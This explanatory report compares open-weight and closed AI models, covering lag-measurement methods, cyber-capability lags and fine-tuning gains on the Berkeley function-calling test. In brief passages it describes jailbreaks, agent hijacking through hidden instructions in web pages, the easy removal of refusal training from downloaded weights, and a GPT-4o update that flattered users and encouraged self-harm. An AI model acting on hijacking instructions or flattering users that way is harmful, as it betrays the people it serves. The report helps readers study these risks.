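# How quickly reliability gaps close after an open-weight AI model is released

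## What does it mean for a reliability gap to close?

An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, runs only on its developer's service or with a licensed host, and its users never hold the weights. The best closed models have usually been ahead, by about four months in general capability according to the May 2026 entry in *Open-weight models*, a running list of comparisons by the research group Epoch AI. They may also work more dependably, and that difference is a reliability gap. Since outsiders can retrain an open-weight model, a gap at release may not last. Whether it has closed depends on the measure and the rival model chosen. A smaller gap does not by itself show who narrowed it.

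### Weights, fine-tuning and release

A language model is a network of simple processing units, and each weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit acts on another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that training adjusts these numbers when the model makes mistakes. The finished weights are stored in a file. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model has 116.8 billion parameters and takes up 60.8 gibibytes, which fits on a single high-end graphics processor. OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours to produce that file, but anyone with a fast home connection can copy it in an afternoon.

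The first stage of training, pre-training, gives a model broad knowledge by running a huge and varied body of material through the network. Fine-tuning then continues training on a far smaller, selected set of examples, or rewards the model for outputs that people prefer or that a program can check. Fine-tuning can be cheap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training, which suggests that fine-tuning will correct bad behavior more easily than it will add missing knowledge.

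When someone modifies a released model and publishes the result, the original is called the parent model and the new version is called a derivative. Community fine-tuning is further training of released weights by people other than the developer. It doesn't change the parent, so users get the improvement only if they adopt the derivative.

A developer cannot withdraw open weights after releasing them. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and returned to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same for everyone using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the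 social enterprise Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, points out that the host of a closed model can give every user a fix at once, while a fix to open weights helps only those who choose to adopt it. A gap can therefore be closed in the version on a model-sharing site but remain in the products that people use.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is whether a model can do a task at all. Reliability is how consistently it gets right the tasks it can do, across repeated, varied or hostile inputs. A learner driver who gets into a tight parking space on the third try is capable of it but not yet reliable, whereas a delivery driver does it every time, even in the rain, in an unfamiliar van, with someone honking behind.

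Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, put numbers on the difference. They gave models 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, a method engineers use to compute how structures behave under load, with five tries at each. Pass@3 estimates the chance that at least one of three tries succeeds, and Pass³ the chance that all three do. For a task with *n* tries and *c* successes,

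Pass@3 = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, 3) / C(*n*, 3)

Pass³ = C(*c*, 3) / C(*n*, 3)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Suppose a model succeeds on three tries out of five. Five tries contain ten different groups of three. Only two tries failed, so every group includes a success and Pass@3 is 100%. Just one group consists entirely of successes, so Pass³ is 10%. Averaged over all the tasks, Claude Opus 5, working as an agent that could run and revise its own code, scored 96.5% on Pass@3 and 77.1% on Pass³. An exploratory arrangement in which one agent wrote the code and another tested it reached 88.8% on Pass³, and nobody had retrained anything.

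AI models have become more capable faster than they have become more reliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 closed models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It divides reliability into consistency (the same outcome when a task is repeated), robustness (steady performance when the wording or surrounding software changes), predictability (confidence that matches actual success) and safety (limited damage when something fails). Overall reliability, which the paper calculates as the average of the first three, improved only a little over 24 months, while accuracy rose. It barely changed on GAIA, a set of open-ended assistant tasks that require web browsing and file handling.

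METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is more hopeful in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It estimates how long a task, in human working time, models can complete at a given success rate. The trends at 50% and 80% success look very similar, so METR expects the same at higher rates. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because METR measures success across many tasks, whereas Rabanser and colleagues also checked whether a model repeats its own result on a single task. METR also acknowledges that an accurate figure for 99% success, the range that matters most for software that runs unattended, would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

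Rabanser and colleagues leave out deliberate attacks. Doing the same here would miss a good deal, because an attacker can keep a private copy of an open-weight model and practise on it. The definition above therefore includes the word "hostile".

A reliability gap is the difference between an open-weight model and the best closed model on a reliability measure, and its size depends heavily on the test. *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 closed and eight open-weight models on 56 brain-imaging tasks. With step-by-step instructions, the best closed model scored 0.994 out of 1 and the best open-weight model 0.845, a gap of 0.149. Without the instructions, but with the same data and goals, the best scores were 0.949 and 0.658, and the gap nearly doubled to 0.291. Part of this larger gap probably reflects missing knowledge rather than unreliable execution. *NIBench* also ran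 its open-weight models locally, which tends to exclude the largest ones. Even so, the scores with instructions were a poor guide to how well these models perform without them.

The weaknesses covered here are hallucination, faulty tool calls and vulnerability to attack. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact, such as a court precedent that does not exist. A model can avoid hallucinating by knowing the answer or by abstaining, which means declining to answer or saying it does not know. A tool call is a model's structured request to run an outside function, such as a search or a booking. Tool-call accuracy is how often the model picks the right function and fills in the right details. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. In agent hijacking, instructions hidden in data that an agent reads, such as a web page, make it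 act for an attacker. For both kinds of attack, testers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their aim.

### Safeguards in the weights and around them

Two kinds of safeguard protect against such attacks. Model-level safeguards are protective behaviours trained into the weights, such as refusing dangerous requests, and every copy of the model includes them. System-level safeguards operate around the model and exist only where a host runs them. They include filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring for misuse, and bans on abusive accounts. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that monitoring, filters and bans all require control over access to the model, which the developer gives up by releasing the weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but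 Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial for users to disable.

A downloaded model still has its refusal training, but later changes to the model may remove it. AISI says that anyone who has the weights can often reverse this training easily. Tse and colleagues report that even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets can weaken a model's safety training as a side effect. Someone who retrains a model to book flights more accurately may therefore make it easier to jailbreak, which would narrow one reliability gap and widen another.

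The division also complicates measurement. An attack on a closed model through its developer's service has to get past both the filter and the model, while the same attack on downloaded weights only has to get past the model, so part of the measured gap is due to the filter. OpenAI warns that some businesses using gpt-oss will need extra safeguards to replicate the system-level protections of its own products. Such safeguards help less against jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user and can switch off a filter on his own machine, than against hijackings, where the user is the victim and has good reason to leave it on.

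### Three routes to a smaller gap

Released weights do not improve with age. If a gap shrinks, someone has done something, and there are three main candidates.

Community fine-tuning refers only to cases where someone outside the developer fine-tunes the weights and publishes a derivative. A developer that retrains its own model and publishes the result is making a new release.

A gap may also close because someone has repaired the serving stack, the software and settings a host uses to run a model's weights. Models learn in training to expect conversations in one exact format. For gpt-oss, the format marks where each message begins and ends and puts reasoning, tool calls and final answers in separate channels. The host must also remove the model's old reasoning from earlier turns. OpenAI says that using the format correctly is critical to getting the best performance from the models. A host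 that gets it wrong can make a capable model score badly. In *AgentFloor* (2026), a test that arranges tool-use tasks in tiers of difficulty, Mistral's small 24-billion-parameter model passed 96% and 93% of tasks on two of the lower tiers, then 16% on the next. The paper says this drop is consistent with a mismatch in the template for tool calls rather than a limit of the model. If so, correcting the template would greatly raise the score without changing the weights. *How far behind are open models?* warns that faults at third-party hosts may also inflate the gap measured in headline comparisons, because people who run private tests often use these hosts to keep their questions secret.

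Finally, a gap can close because a developer releases a better model. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, combined four benchmarks into a single score and found Llama-2-70B at 39.9 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo at 75.7. Open models made up that difference only in July 2024, when Meta released Llama-3.1-405B, which scored 86. Meta had trained a successor nearly six times the size of Llama-2, but nobody had repaired Llama-2 itself, so anyone still running the old weights was no better off. These scores measure capability, but the same reasoning applies to reliability.

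Comparisons can easily give community fine-tuning all the credit for a closing gap. A lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model reaching it, and published lags generally track whichever open-weight model is best at each date. Epoch AI's index works this way, so a shorter lag there usually reflects developers' new releases. Attributing an improvement to fine-tuning requires running the parent model and its fine-tuned derivative on the same test and the same serving stack. Even a before-and-after comparison of one model at one host is confounded if the host updated its software in between.

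### The release-day gap and the moving gap

The best closed model also changes over time. The release-day gap is always the gap to the closed model that was best when the open weights were released. The moving gap is the gap to whichever closed model is best at the time of measurement. In the following invented example, a developer releases an open-weight model in January, and by July an outside group has published a fine-tuned derivative. The scores are percentages of correct tool calls.

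| Invented figures | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | 60 (parent) | 76 (derivative) |
| Best closed model | 75 | 94 |
| Release-day gap | 15 points | closed (derivative 1 point ahead) |
| Moving gap | 15 points | 18 points |

The outside group can truthfully announce that it has overtaken the model that led in January, even though a customer choosing between open and closed models in July faces a wider gap than before. Something like this happened to Mixtral-8x7B, an open model released in December 2023. According to SemiAnalysis, it brought open models closer to GPT-4, but GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o then pulled ahead.

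Which gap matters depends on the decision. A clinic that needs 75% of its bookings to go through unaided has a fixed bar, so in the example it could switch to the derivative in July regardless of how the closed leaders were doing. A firm whose competitors all use the newest closed model has to watch the moving gap. That gap can also shrink because scores cannot exceed the top of the scale. In the brain-imaging tests of Zhong and colleagues, the best closed model already scores 0.994 when it has instructions, so it has almost no room to improve on that version of the test, and gains by open-weight models will narrow the gap.

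## How is a lag measured, and how far behind are open-weight models now?

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released the open-weight model V4 Pro in April 2026. Its own test results put the model about two months behind leading American ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), ran different tests and estimated a lag of about eight months. To calculate a lag, an evaluator has to choose the tests, decide when two scores count as equal and pick a date to count from. Any of these choices can change the result by months. Most estimates for 2026 are between three and ten months, and all of them concern capability.

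### Epoch AI's day-by-day comparison

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of questions or tasks, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scores 158. To measure the lag on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the highest-scoring open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the overall leader was not significantly better than that model. The lag is the time between those two dates, and it averaged four months over the period.

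The lag estimate depends heavily on how Epoch defines "significantly". Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch repeatedly resamples the benchmark results at random, so that some appear more than once and others drop out, and recalculates the index each time. If the open-weight model beats an earlier leader in at least 5% of these samples, Epoch treats it as having plausibly caught up. When Epoch instead required the best estimate of the open-weight model's score to be higher than the leader's, the average lag rose to six months.

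For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, came out on April 20, 2026, and scores 151.6. That is between GPT-5 (150.0, released August 7, 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released November 18, 2025). Considering only these three models and using the strict rule, K2.6 has passed GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro, so its lag is counted from Gemini 3 Pro's release. K2.6 was therefore five months behind on the day it came out. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model arrives, and by May 28 it is just over six months. Under the looser rule, K2.6 might also count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, because a gap of about two points is small compared with the uncertainty in either score. The count would then start later.

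Counting instead from the release of GPT-5, the last model that K2.6 has overtaken, gives a lag of more than eight months from the same scores. Published comparisons often take this form ("about as good as model X, which came out in month Y"), so they can make open-weight models look further behind than Epoch's figure does, even when the evaluators agree about how good every model is.

Epoch also reports the gap in index points, which avoids having to decide when to start counting. The gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch's earlier calculation, published in October 2025, found a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind, because the choice of catch-up rule alone changes the estimate by two months. Epoch suspects that its method understates the gap,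 partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and partly because closed developers don't always release their best models.

### A clock for each threshold

The threshold clock measures lag on one benchmark at a time. It sets thresholds along the benchmark's scale, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between a closed model first crossing each threshold and an open-weight model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on September 12, 2024, was the first model to cross several thresholds. DeepSeek's R1 crossed some of the same ones on January 20, 2025, a lag of 130 days, or 4.3 months. If the same two models determine the lag at several thresholds on one benchmark, the method counts them once.

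A 2026 count of this kind covers 17 benchmarks and about 110 crossings. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private benchmarks, whose questions are not openly available, and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones. Both lags were shortest around the release of R1 and have grown since.

A model can cross individual thresholds well before its average catches up, so the 4.3 months for R1 is not the time it took to match o1-preview in general. R1 was still 12.1 points behind in SemiAnalysis's average of several reasoning tests. DeepSeek's updated version of R1 closed that gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview came out.

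Missing results can also make the recorded lag too long, because the open-weight model that would have crossed a threshold first may never have been tested on that benchmark. Somebody therefore has to decide which crossings to trust. In the 17-benchmark count, Claude Opus 4.7 made these decisions and people overruled it in some cases, always to include a crossing it had rejected. Luck affects the lag too, since the first model to cross a threshold will often be one that scored unusually well by chance. Testers generally run more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances at a lucky early crossing.

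A lag can also be dated to either its start or its end. R1 took 4.3 months to match o1-preview on those thresholds, from September 2024 to January 2025. Dating the lag to September gives a forward-looking figure, which measures how long that month's closed models stayed ahead. Dating it to January gives a backward-looking figure, which measures how old the closed models' performance was when an open-weight model matched it.

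Forward-looking averages are too low for recent months because they leave out gaps that are still open, which are the slower ones. Suppose closed models cross four thresholds in January, and by July open-weight models have crossed two of them, after three and five months. The average of those two gaps is four months. The other two have already lasted six months, so the average of all four must be more than five, and could be far more if one of them takes two years. The 17-benchmark count avoids this problem by using backward-looking dates, which allows a fair comparison between this year and earlier years. It still can't be used to predict when open-weight models will reach today's best closed models.

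A simpler measure gives shorter lags and the opposite trend. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies one to a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, using only the 23 open-weight models that set a new record among such models. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had fallen to 3.4 months by June 2026, when GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched GPT-5.4. The early peak is less certain, partly because the index consists of today's hard tests, on which models from 2023 and early 2024 score so low that their order is noisy. The recent figures don't have this problem, but they depend on a single index.

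### CAISI's common scale

CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. If students sit different exams, their raw marks are hard to compare, so examiners estimate how able each student is and how difficult each question is at the same time. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

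p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the actual results. CAISI converts ability into points, and a 400-point difference means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 90% chance is odds of 9.

CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, then by this formula GPT-5.5 would have a chance of about 93% and Opus 4.6 about 76%. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

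CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives no lag in months, but it rates GLM-5.2 as similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, in December 2025. That lag is two months shorter than the one for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, although the two open-weight models scored within 2.1 points of each other on seven of the eight tests they share in CAISI's table. GLM-5.2 was clearly better only on a set of hacking challenges, with 39% against an estimated 32%. Some of the two-month difference may come from changes CAISI made to its tests between the two assessments. The list for GLM-5.2 no longer includes ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles on which V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 79%.

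There are reasonable objections to CAISI's numbers. The formula assumes that if one model is better than another, it is better by the same factor on every task. But V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on a mathematics test, 97% to 92%, and lost 44% to 60% on PortBench, which involves rewriting programs in another language. A single ability score can't represent both results. The weighting is also debatable. CAISI gave five subject areas equal weight in April, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test in its results table, so one set of puzzles may have counted for as much as all the mathematics. Outsiders can't check PortBench, because CAISI built it and keeps it private. CAISI's scores also don't always match other people's. It reported 63% for Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2, where the official figure is about 69%, because it averages the tasks differently.

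CAISI can answer some of these objections. It committed to its set of tests in advance, so it did not pick tests because DeepSeek did badly on them. It also ran V4 Pro on its own machines with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's published result on a science test to check its setup. A different way of averaging ARC-AGI-2 scores affects the closed models too. The choice of subjects and weights is harder to defend because there is no correct choice, so the lag of "about 8 months" is best read as a result for CAISI's particular mix.

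CAISI's charts also compare the best American models with the best Chinese ones, whereas Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones. This makes little difference now because the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but if an American company took the lead in open weights, CAISI's line for China would not show it.

### The lag on cyber tasks

Cyber capability has had the most official attention. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. AISI also tested models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that an agent has to break into step by step. The range for which it published results has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven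 months older. Based on both results, AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. Losing track would be partly a reliability failure, and may be one reason the lag is longer on the ranges.

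CAISI likewise matched GLM-5.2's cyber capability to Opus 4.6. The two institutes used mostly different tests, so their agreement is some evidence for a lag of about four months. Epoch AI later estimated a longer lag. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, leads the open-weight models on a cyber version of Epoch's index, and Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it scores about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the underlying scores: 160 for GLM-5.3, 157 for GPT-5.4 from March and 162 for GPT-5.5 from April. By October the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

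A model can gain a particular ability while remaining behind on the overall score. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3 is strong at building complete software exploits without human help. They describe Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier, as the first model that could do this. Mythos Preview is still five points ahead on Epoch's cyber index. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the same pattern would appear on any task with a pass mark that several models of unequal skill can reach.

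UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, but gave no lag in months. K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step range on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Hosting restrictions limited the evaluation to a few tests, and K3's overall cyber score comes from one benchmark of 41 tasks. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi estimated that K3 was at least four months behind in general capability, with a median guess of six. He added that the months are "denser now", meaning that closed models improve more in each one. The same lag in months can therefore mean a larger gap in skill now than it did in earlier years.

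The newest figure comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026). Moonshot's successor model matches Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new cyber ranges, and AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a service in October and published the weights in November. The lag is therefore about four months to the service and about five to the weights, and only the second figure matters to anyone who wants to modify the model.

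### Why the estimates differ

The table shows the lag in months for the two open-weight models that several groups tested, with the comparable closed model in brackets. Where the tester did not state the lag, the figure is the time between the release dates of the open-weight model and the closed one.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | about 2 (GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6) | 2 or less (between Opus 4.7 and 4.8) |
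| Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb | 2.2 (Sonnet 4.6) | 3.4 (GPT-5.4) |
| Short cyber tasks, AISI | 5 (Opus 4.5) | 4 (Opus 4.6) |
| Cyber ranges, AISI | about 7 or more (below Sonnet 4.5) | just under 7 (Opus 4.5) |
| Agent tasks, SemiAnalysis | not given | 6 (GPT-5.2) |
| Overall capability, CAISI | about 8 (GPT-5) | about 6 (GPT-5.2) |

The developers report the shortest lags, as one would expect, since they choose which benchmarks to publish and can prepare for them. Even without cheating, test questions that circulate online can end up in training data (known as contamination), and a developer can train on practice tasks that resemble a well-known test. Both raise scores more than they improve the underlying skill. Private tests limit both, which is the usual explanation for why the lag is 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks but 4 to 6 months on public ones.

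It is probably not the whole explanation. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro was also far behind on the hacking challenges, which are public, scoring 32% against 71% for GPT-5.5. It was almost level on the public mathematics tests, but the leading models score close to 100% on those and can't go much higher. So part of the difference between public and private tests may be due to how hard they are. In the 17-benchmark count, all three reasoning benchmarks are private, so the effect of secrecy can't be separated from the effect of the subject.

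Private tests have flaws too, and some make open-weight models look worse than they are. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and the organisers of ARC-AGI have to send their questions to closed developers' servers to test their models. If this exposure helped closed models reach thresholds early, the measured lag is too long. Testers can also underestimate an open-weight model if they don't know which prompt its developer recommends. Z.ai recommends a particular prompt for mathematics, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5 to 10% without it.

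High agent benchmark scores can also overstate how useful a model is. SemiAnalysis accepts that Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on its own composite, which would reduce the measured lag to almost nothing. Its staff still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to developers training on tasks that imitate public benchmarks.

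Four to eight months is a fair range for the lag in general capability of the best open-weight models in 2026, with the lower end for familiar tests and the upper end for unfamiliar ones. Cyber results fall within about the same range. Open-weight models were also about seven months behind on an Epoch AI test in which models reason about furniture assembly from photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. It is less clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. It has shrunk according to AISI, SemiAnalysis and yaroslavvb, but grown according to Epoch AI and the 17-benchmark count. These sources use different tests, starting dates and rules for deciding when a model has caught up.

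### Timing reliability instead

None of these methods measures reliability, though each could be adapted to do so. The simplest change would be to replace the benchmark score with, for example, the share of correct tool calls, and measure the time to reach a threshold as before. That would not be enough, for several reasons.

A lag in months only makes sense if closed models are improving steadily. Suppose an open-weight model is two points behind. If closed models gain a point a month, the lag is two months. If they gain a tenth of a point a month, the lag is 20 months, and a measurement error of half a point changes it by five months. Reliability may be closer to the second case, since Rabanser and colleagues found that it hardly improved on one set of assistant tasks in two years. Reports should therefore give reliability gaps in points as well as months.

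Reliability can also get worse. The threshold clock records only the first time a model crosses a threshold. That is reasonable for capability, because developers rarely release a flagship less capable than the last one. But a new model can invent more facts than its predecessor, and the clock would not record the decline.

An average score also doesn't show whether a model fails the same tasks every time. One model might solve the same 60% of tasks every time, and another might solve every task on 60% of tries. CAISI's formula would give them the same ability score, but Pass³, the chance of three successes in three tries, would be 60% for the first and about 22% for the second. To tell them apart, a tester has to run each task several times and keep the individual results.

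Each weakness covered here needs its own rule for measuring the lag. A model that declines every question makes no false statements, so a hallucination threshold has to include a minimum share of questions answered, for example "no more than 5% false while answering at least 80%". Attackers keep inventing new ways to jailbreak and hijack models, so a closed model's attack success rate from last year can't be fairly compared with an open-weight model's rate on newer attacks. The closed model has to be tested again on the new attacks, which is impossible if its developer has withdrawn it. The tester must also decide whether to leave the closed model's filters on. CAISI turned them off to measure capability and on to measure safeguards, and the lag could differ greatly between the two settings.

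The largest change would be to follow one open-weight model and its derivatives. The methods above all switch to each new leader, so they cannot show whether anyone improved a model after its release. A researcher would measure the parent model's gap on release day, then test the parent and its derivatives every month under the same conditions until one of them closed the gap. If none did, she would report the gap as still open, for the reason given earlier about unfinished gaps. She would also pick the best derivative on one set of questions and score it on another, because among thousands of derivatives some will do well by luck.

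No published study appears to have done this, or to have measured a lag for hallucination, tool-call accuracy or resistance to attack as Epoch AI and others have for capability. SemiAnalysis comes close. One of its four agent benchmarks, τ³-banking, tests how well agents handle banking customers' requests, but SemiAnalysis gives a catch-up time only for the four combined. CAISI has compared several open-weight models' resistance to hijacking but has not calculated a lag. The available evidence consists of scattered before-and-after tests on particular models, and any estimate of how fast reliability improves after release has to start from those.

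## How much of the tool-use gap does community fine-tuning close, and how soon?

Such before-and-after tests are easiest to find for tool calling, because researchers at the University of California, Berkeley have run a public test of it since early 2024, and many fine-tuners report their scores. On single requests, outsiders closed two thirds or more of the gap for several small models within eight months of the parent model's release. One larger model was already good at calling tools, and its derivative did worse. Derivatives that handled single requests well tended to fail in longer conversations until someone trained them for those.

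### What a tool call is and how Berkeley scores one

A language model needs the program around it to run tools such as a weather lookup. The program sends the model the user's question and a list of functions, each with a name, a description and the parameters it needs. If the user asks about the weather in Sydney, the model should reply with a short piece of structured text, usually JSON, that names the weather function and sets the city to "Sydney". The program runs the function and returns the result, and the model then answers the user or makes another call. The model can pick the wrong function, fill in a parameter wrongly, break the format so that the program can't read the call, or call a function when none on the list fits.

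*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the test that has become standard. Its main method converts the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the function's name from its arguments and their values. A program can then check each part against the function's documentation and a list of acceptable answers, ignoring differences in spacing. *Notation Matters* (2026) points out that this avoids the cost and variability of having another language model judge the answers.

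A call can look right and still not work, so the early versions also ran some of the calls and checked the results (*APIGen*, 2024). Other questions test whether a model avoids calling a tool when none fits. If the user asks for 1 + 2 and the only available function multiplies, the correct output is an empty list.

In the September 2024 version, the overall score is the plain average of ten categories. Eight involve making calls, one tests whether the model refrains from calling when no tool fits, and one tests whether it makes a call when a tool does fit. A model that never produces a readable call therefore gets 100% for refraining, zero for everything else and 10% overall. One derivative, Hermes-2-Theta-Llama-3-70B, scored exactly that.

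### The leaderboard in 2024

In March 2024, Willison noted in *Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard* that the leaderboard's top ten contained only one non-proprietary model, Gorilla OpenFunctions, which the Berkeley team had trained itself. Today's closed models are far better than the ones ranked then.

*xLAM* (2024) reports that by September 3, the software company Salesforce's fine-tuned version of Mixtral-8x22B was in first place, with a score of 87.31%. The French developer Mistral had released the original open-weight model in April. Three more of Salesforce's xLAM models were in the top twenty.

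*Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the most useful record, a full table from September 20, 2024. A GPT-4 version ranks first with 85.79. MeetKai's Functionary-Medium, a 70-billion-parameter derivative, is seventh with 82.55, and the 8-billion-parameter version is thirteenth with 80.21. The only other open-weight model in the top ten is Meta's own Llama-3-70B-Instruct, so part of the progress since March came from Meta itself. The table omits the Salesforce model that led on September 3.

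The best closed-model score on this test hardly changed between January and August 2024. The leading GPT-4 version dated from January, and OpenAI's GPT-4o from August scored 78.87 at best. For any open-weight model released between those dates, the release-day gap and the moving gap were therefore the same. The top closed-model score has seldom stayed steady for eight months since then.

### Parents and derivatives in the same table

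MeetKai's small Functionary model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, came within 5.6 points of GPT-4 less than two months after Meta released Llama 3.1 in July. The table has no row for Llama 3.1, but with the older Llama 3 8B as the baseline, Functionary appears to close 76% of the gap. The true share is probably lower, because that figure also counts Meta's own improvements between the two versions, including training for tool use.

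The table also includes derivatives of Llama 3 itself. The research company Nous Research fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version into Hermes 2 Pro, which scored 66.18, compared with 62.70 for Meta's instruction-tuned model. GPT-4 was 23.09 points ahead of Meta's model, so Hermes closed 15% of the gap in at most five months. With the 70-billion-parameter version, the Hermes derivative scored 74.78, lower than the 81.59 for Meta's model. That put Hermes 11 points behind GPT-4, compared with 4.2 points for Meta's model.

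Part of this may come from how the testers requested function calls. They described the functions to Meta's models in an ordinary prompt but used a dedicated function-calling mode for Hermes. That choice can matter more than fine-tuning, since Mistral's large model scored 78.78 in one of its function-calling modes and 27.87 with an ordinary prompt.

Lin and colleagues, most of whom work at the phone maker OPPO or at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, provide better pairs of parent and derivative models. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen models into a family called Hammer, and tested the Hammer models and two xLAM models alongside their parents. Their comparison uses only the syntax-tree and relevance categories, on which the leading GPT-4 version averages 83.5. The table below gives the approximate number of months from the parent's release to the derivative's first reported results.

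| Parent and derivative | Parent's score | Derivative's score | Share of gap closed | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, Hammer-7B | 72.8 | 80.1 | 68% | 3–4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, Hammer-1.5B | 46.9 | 71.2 | 66% | 3–4 |
| Qwen1.5-4B, Hammer-4B | 32.9 | 72.9 | 79% | 7–8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B, xLAM-7B | 17.7 | 75.2 | 87% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, xLAM-1.3B | 16.8 | 71.0 | 81% | 7–8 |

The weakest parent models show the largest shares mainly because fine-tuning teaches them to produce calls at all. DeepSeek-Coder-7B scored 99.5% for holding back when no function fitted and 0% for making a call when one did, so it almost never wrote a call that the test could read. Most of its 87% share comes from learning to do so. Qwen2-7B could already produce calls, so its gain of 7.3 points better indicates what fine-tuning does for a competent model.

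Hammer's improvement extended beyond Berkeley's questions. On five other sets of single-request questions, Qwen2-7B averaged 59.8 for choosing the right function and arguments, Hammer-7B 76.2 and GPT-4 78.8, so Hammer-7B closed 86% of the gap between Qwen2-7B and GPT-4. Hammer's developers ran these tests themselves and had an interest in the result.

All these shares depend on taking both scores from the same version of the leaderboard. *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024) reports a June 2024 score of 84.71 for IBM's Granite-20B-FunctionCalling, but the model scored 76.63 in the September table. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score rose from 58.88 in *ChatGLM* (2024) to 62.70 in September. Between these tables, Berkeley added real functions and requests contributed by companies and open-source users. Comparing Granite's June score with GPT-4's September score would give a gap of about one point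 instead of nine.

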